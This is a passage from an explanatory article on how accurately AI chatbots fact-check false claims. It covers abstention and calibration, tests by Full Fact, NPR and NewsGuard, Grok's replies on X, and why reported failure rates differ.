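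| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Right minus wrong | Right minus three times wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 19 | 1 | 95 percent | 18 | 16 |
| 40 percent | 36 | 4 | 90 percent | 32 | 24 |
| 60 percent | 50 | 10 | 83 percent | 40 | 20 |
| 80 percent | 61 | 19 | 76 percent | 42 | 4 |
| 100 percent | 70 | 30 | 70 percent | 40 | −20 |

The best place to stop depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer 80 claims. If it does three times as much harm, it should answer 40. In general, if a wrong verdict costs k times what a right one earns, answering is worthwhile when the chance p of being right satisfies

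p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

That gives a minimum of 50 percent when k is 1 and 75 percent when k is 3.

By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's results in the 61,514-claim study are better than GPT-3.5's only if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. That seems a reasonable assumption for a tool that labels strangers' posts as false, but it may not be for one that helps a journalist decide what to look at first.

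### Does confidence track accuracy?

In the table above, answering fewer claims raises accuracy only because the model was right more often when it was more confident. If it had gotten 14 right in every group, answering fewer claims would have left its accuracy at 70 percent.

Qazi and colleagues tested nine models without search on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, which 174 organisations had rated clearly true or clearly false. Larger models declined to judge more often and were more accurate when they answered. GPT-4o was right on up to 89 percent of the claims it judged, but under some conditions it judged fewer than 40 percent. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave definite verdicts on up to 88 percent of claims and was right on about 60 percent of those. Calling every claim false would have been right 59 percent of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, judged 72 percent of claims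 and was right on 84 percent of those, at an estimated cost of $89 per 1,000 claims, compared with about $2 for GPT-4o.

Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. The comparison is loose, because they measured how often a model committed to a verdict, not its confidence. An answer such as "this is probably false" counted as no verdict, so a model that hedged looked unconfident even when its answer was right. The practical warning still holds, since the cheapest models were the most likely to commit to a wrong verdict. Large models also declined to judge more often on claims about the Global South, where their coverage was 22 to 28 percent lower than on claims about the Global North.

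Researchers can instead ask a model how sure it is, with mixed results. In *CornellNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, Duesterwald, Arora and Cardie (2025) report that GPT-4 can usefully rate its confidence on numerical claims, and they used those ratings to filter its predictions. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found stated confidence less reliable on three fact-checking datasets than a signal that combines the model's internal probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning. It measured reliability by calibration error, the average gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right.

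More recent models can still be poor judges of their own answers when the questions are hard. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), five models were asked for their confidence on 200 specialist medical questions. The last column gives the ROC-AUC for using that confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy | ROC-AUC of stated confidence |
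|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 57.5 percent | 61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.0 percent | 54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 31.0 percent | 53 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.5 percent | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.0 percent | 41 |

On medical exam questions like these, a system that searches the web only when the model is unsure would skip the search for many of the model's wrong answers. This may not hold for viral claims, and with 200 questions, each figure in the last column has a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

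## Claims too new to be remembered

When a rumour is a few hours old, no model can have been trained on a verdict about it, and a web search usually won't find one either, because fact-checkers haven't published any yet. Tests built from fact-checkers' archives don't cover this situation, since a claim enters an archive only after someone has rated it.

Many rumours never get a rating. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that spread on Twitter around the 2022 American midterm elections. They searched Google for fact-checks of each rumour and found them for only 63, or 47 percent. The median fact-check came four days after the rumour appeared, and on average 79 percent of the posts spreading a rumour came before its fact-check. Fact-checkers covered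 all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of 32 about obstacles to voting. True coverage may be a little higher, since the researchers counted only outlets that a media-rating site considered unbiased and highly credible.

A missing fact-check matters less if ordinary news reports can settle the claim, but sometimes those are missing too. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit of four chatbots, uses the term "data void" for a topic on which good sources have published little. A chatbot that searches such a topic has to use whatever exists, which for an invented story may be only the invention itself. For example, Full Fact asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One of Google's Gemini models correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had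 intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as support.

The model is left with its background knowledge, common sense and any search results. How much these help depends heavily on the claim.

### Asking before the fact-check exists

Full Fact's reporters know which false claims they are about to debunk, so they can question chatbots before the debunking is published. In February 2026 they began doing this routinely, asking a neutrally worded question that a reader might ask and repeating it after their article came out. They used ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), all through the companies' interfaces for software developers. Grok is the chatbot built into the social network X.

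In August 2026 Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Of these, 33 were claims that at least one model got wrong before publication, and six were errors that appeared or persisted afterwards. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the list is good evidence of the kinds of errors models make, but not of how often they make them.

Of the 33 claims, 27 concern a picture or a video. In 14, someone had fabricated or edited the image, usually with AI. In another 11, the images were real but came from a different place, time or event. The remaining two involve a video game clip and a scene from an Egyptian television series, and ChatGPT identified both as real footage involving Israeli forces.

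Several of the fakes illustrated events that really happened. A passenger nearly went through the window of a Ryanair plane, arsonists attacked a Jewish charity's ambulances in London, and the Artemis II mission flew. A search confirms each event, and nothing in the pictures seems unlikely, so search and common sense both suggest that the pictures are real. As with the Philippine earthquake clip, only the pictures themselves and their history can show that they are fake.

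The models may not have had access to the images or videos. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the files themselves. The objection is fair, but a model that can't open a link could answer that it can't tell. ChatGPT instead matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to a specific Israeli news outlet, a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv. Grok also placed the fire in Tel Aviv and attributed it to an Iranian missile.

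Grok was wrong on 23 of the 33 claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 10, ChatGPT on 9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 7. The ranking is rough because Full Fact does not say whether every model was asked every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors included dismissing genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and a model that became more suspicious of pictures would presumably make more mistakes like that.

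### What changed after publication

The table gives some of the claims for which Full Fact described both rounds of answers.

| Claim | Models wrong before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| A fake picture shows the Ryanair window | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three corrected |
| A Bengali-language Green Party campaign video shows an election victory party | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both corrected |
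| The commentator Katie Hopkins confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Corrected, citing Full Fact |
| An AI-generated picture shows Earth from Artemis II | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Grok corrected, both Gemini models still wrong |
| A fake picture shows a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok still wrong |
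| Footage of a September 2025 march shows one from May 2026 | ChatGPT, all three Gemini models | Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrong |

Publishing the fact-checks seems to have helped, since in several cases the corrected answer cited Full Fact's article. DeVerna and colleagues also found that models did better when given summaries of PolitiFact's checks.

A correction can also bring a new mistake. Grok correctly denied that Keir Starmer, as prime minister, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from Britain, but it attributed a made-up remark about the country's "moral compass" to Mamdani. After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok dropped the remark but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Grok's memory was most likely out of date, though Full Fact doesn't explain the error.

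Google replied that Full Fact had used old models through a channel most people never see, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. The complaint about old models is reasonable for the two 2.5 models, but less so for 3.1 Pro. The retest is weak evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, when Gemini could find the fact-checks online.

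Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda*, reports that Morgan Wack and other researchers found that models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76 percent of those that none had. Part of that gap may arise because fact-checkers tend to pick stories that other journalists also cover. Still, the 76 percent rate suggests that models can reject many false narratives without a certified fact-check. These figures don't measure how often models would wrongly reject a true story.

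### Thirty questions built on propaganda

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran a test in July 2026 with more encouraging results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how they took 15 false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the supposed event had happened, and the other assumed it had and asked why.

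NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results for the same questions from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, along with any AI-written summaries at the top of the page.

One narrative concerned the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery in Ukraine's capital. Russia shelled it in June 2026, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The leading question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" To answer correctly, a model has to reject the premise, whereas one that simply tries to be helpful would supply a motive. All six chatbots and Google's AI summary rejected it, and Gemini traced the story to a Russian disinformation campaign.

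This claim is easier to check than most new ones. A model has learned in training that Russia has been attacking Ukrainian cities for years, common sense makes it doubtful that a government would bomb a landmark in its own capital, and coverage of such a strike was presumably easy to find. The chatbots did worse when a fake was attributed to a respectable source. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers given medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A video impersonating the magazine had made the claim, and pro-Russian sites had spread it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end of its answer.

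NPR checked whether each answer opened with an accurate reply, accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It counted answers that did all three as debunkings, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel reports 12 complete failures out of 180 answers, or 7 percent, which leaves roughly 33 muddled ones.

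The search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages, or 15 percent. A page failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is lenient because a page with one good link among several bad ones passes, and the reader still has to choose the right link. The chatbots' advantage is therefore probably real, although 15 narratives make a small sample and including Yandex may have raised the search engines' failure rate. The AI summaries at the top of result pages did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines. Google's summaries mostly debunked the narratives, while Bing's mostly did not.

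The sources a chatbot found also seem to have mattered. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. ChatGPT handled a similar problem well when asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign. It pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts, not from audited data.

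Some of the narratives were seven months old when NewsGuard asked chatbots about them, and NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of each. The test is therefore better evidence of how chatbots handle false stories after corrections have had time to appear, and it doesn't measure how they handle a rumour in its first hours.

### Asking Grok under a post

On X, people reply "@grok is this true?" to posts that are still spreading, and the chatbot answers underneath. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025.

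Human fact-checkers rated 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check? True!* that three hired professionals rated 188 posts in a later version of the study. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time.

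On the later figures, Grok agrees with a professional about as often as another professional does. That is a loose standard, because professionals agree with each other on only 59 percent of posts. With 188 posts, each figure also has a margin of error of around 7 points. Agreement rates also don't measure how serious a mistake is. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated, but one answered "true" and the other "false" on only 13.6 percent. Most of their disagreements therefore involved a verdict in the middle, as with PolitiFact's neighbouring ratings.

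Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through its developer interface, and these agreed with the fact-checkers more than the bot on X had, possibly because the bot had to reply at once. If the researchers ran the other versions later, those versions could have found reports published after the bot answered.

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and found that the median reply took 59 seconds. X also has Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write and that appear under a post if enough other volunteers with differing views find them helpful. Only 3.3 percent of the posts people had asked Grok about displayed a note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a similarly small overlap in a separate sample, where 4.9 percent of 69,157 posts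 had received any note. For most of these posts, Grok's answer was therefore the only check readers could see on the page.

The mix of claims is very different from that in a fact-checker's archive. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4 percent true. Models' tendency to answer "no" helps them on PolitiFact claims, but it would give the wrong answer on about half of these posts if Grok's verdicts are roughly right. Wack and Warren checked those verdicts with Perplexity, which agreed with 84 percent of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. This is weaker support than human ratings would be, because two chatbots that search the same web can make the same mistake.

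Grok also named a source or included a link in only 30 percent of its answers. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10 percent offered no evidence.

Grok's record looks worst on war footage. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) lists, among Grok's incorrect fact-checks, one of an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that got more than 6.8 million views. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) covers this year's fighting in the Middle East and found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly while citing professional fact-checkers such as Factnameh. ASL19 looked specifically at replies that mentioned Factnameh, so the correct answers it found were mostly about claims that people had already checked. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* strongly advises against trusting Grok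 for any single check of fast-moving news or conflict imagery, though it accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong overall.

Quick answers from chatbots could also lead volunteers to write fewer corrections. Indicator's *Grok is this true* cites a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that in the three months after Grok launched on X, Community Notes had fewer requests, contributors, notes and ratings than projected from the earlier trend. Something other than Grok may have caused the drop. But if chatbots discourage volunteers from writing corrections, there will be fewer to find in later searches.

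### The same question on different days

A chatbot's answer can change even when the facts haven't. Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its chatbot benchmark. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID, so they were mostly easier to research than a fresh rumour. The models answered many of them reliably, but Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that at one point stopped giving a coherent answer.

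The audit on data voids measured this for false claims by putting 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation to four separate copies of each chatbot. Two copies differed on whether to support the claim in 3 to 4 percent of cases for ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2, and in 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This complicates Full Fact's comparison of answers before and after publication, since a model might have changed its answer anyway. Chance is an unlikely explanation when every model that was wrong about the Ryanair picture later got it right, or when the new answer cites the fact-check. It is more plausible when only one model changed its answer on one claim. Asking each question several times in both rounds would have settled whether chance was responsible.

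### Why the tests disagree

Published failure rates for chatbots range from 5 to 35 percent.

| Test | When | Questions about | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Reported March 2025 | Claims from a network of pro-Kremlin sites | 33 percent |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | April 2025 | The same network's claims, some broad and some obscure | 5 percent |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | False claims in the news | 35 percent |
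| NPR | July 2026 | False narratives from three governments | 7 percent completely, about 25 percent with muddled answers |
| Full Fact | February to July 2026 | Claims it was about to debunk | Unknown (33 claims with errors before publication) |

The choice of claims probably accounts for much of the spread in results. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard's March report for using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. In the paper's own audit, only 21 of 416 answers supported the disinformation, and 14 of those came from Gemini. The chatbots linked to the pro-Kremlin network in 34 answers, nearly all of them to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Five of the audit's 13 questions came from NewsGuard, so its prompts were not unusual in drawing out these links. But a test made up only of such prompts gives too pessimistic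 a picture of ordinary use.

Full Fact's list consists mostly of pictures and videos, but only 5 percent of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied were about whether an image or video was authentic. A chatbot could therefore do badly on Full Fact's claims and reasonably well on most of what people ask. Full Fact's list is still a fair sample of an important category, the fake and recycled images that tend to circulate after an attack or an accident.

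How long a claim had been public, and whether it rested on an image, seem to explain the chatbots' errors better than the wording of the questions does. Google complained that the questions from NPR and NewsGuard were "rare" in real use, but the chatbots debunked most of these narratives even though half the questions assumed a falsehood, and Full Fact found many errors with neutral questions.

Access to search can increase the share of both right and wrong answers. According to The Decoder, the share of false answers in NewsGuard's tests of ten chatbots rose from 18 to 35 percent between August 2024 and August 2025, while refusals fell from 31 percent to zero. If all the other answers were debunkings, their share rose from 51 to 65 percent. The chatbots had gained live search over that period. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, NewsGuard blames low-traffic websites,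 social media posts and AI-written content farms, which the models could not tell from credible outlets. By the arithmetic used earlier for declining to judge, the change was worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a right one, which seems doubtful for political rumours.

The scoring rules can matter as much as the answers. NPR's results look excellent if only complete failures count as errors and mediocre if muddled answers count too. Meta AI's answer about the soldiers in France repeated the false story but also warned that it lacked confirmation, so a rule with only two categories has to ignore half of the answer. Wack and Warren had two people read 100 of Grok's replies and sort them into true, false, mixed or declined. When both readers judged a reply clearly true or false, they agreed 99 percent of the time. Across all four categories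 they agreed 84 percent of the time, and almost all the disagreements were over whether Grok had given a mixed answer.
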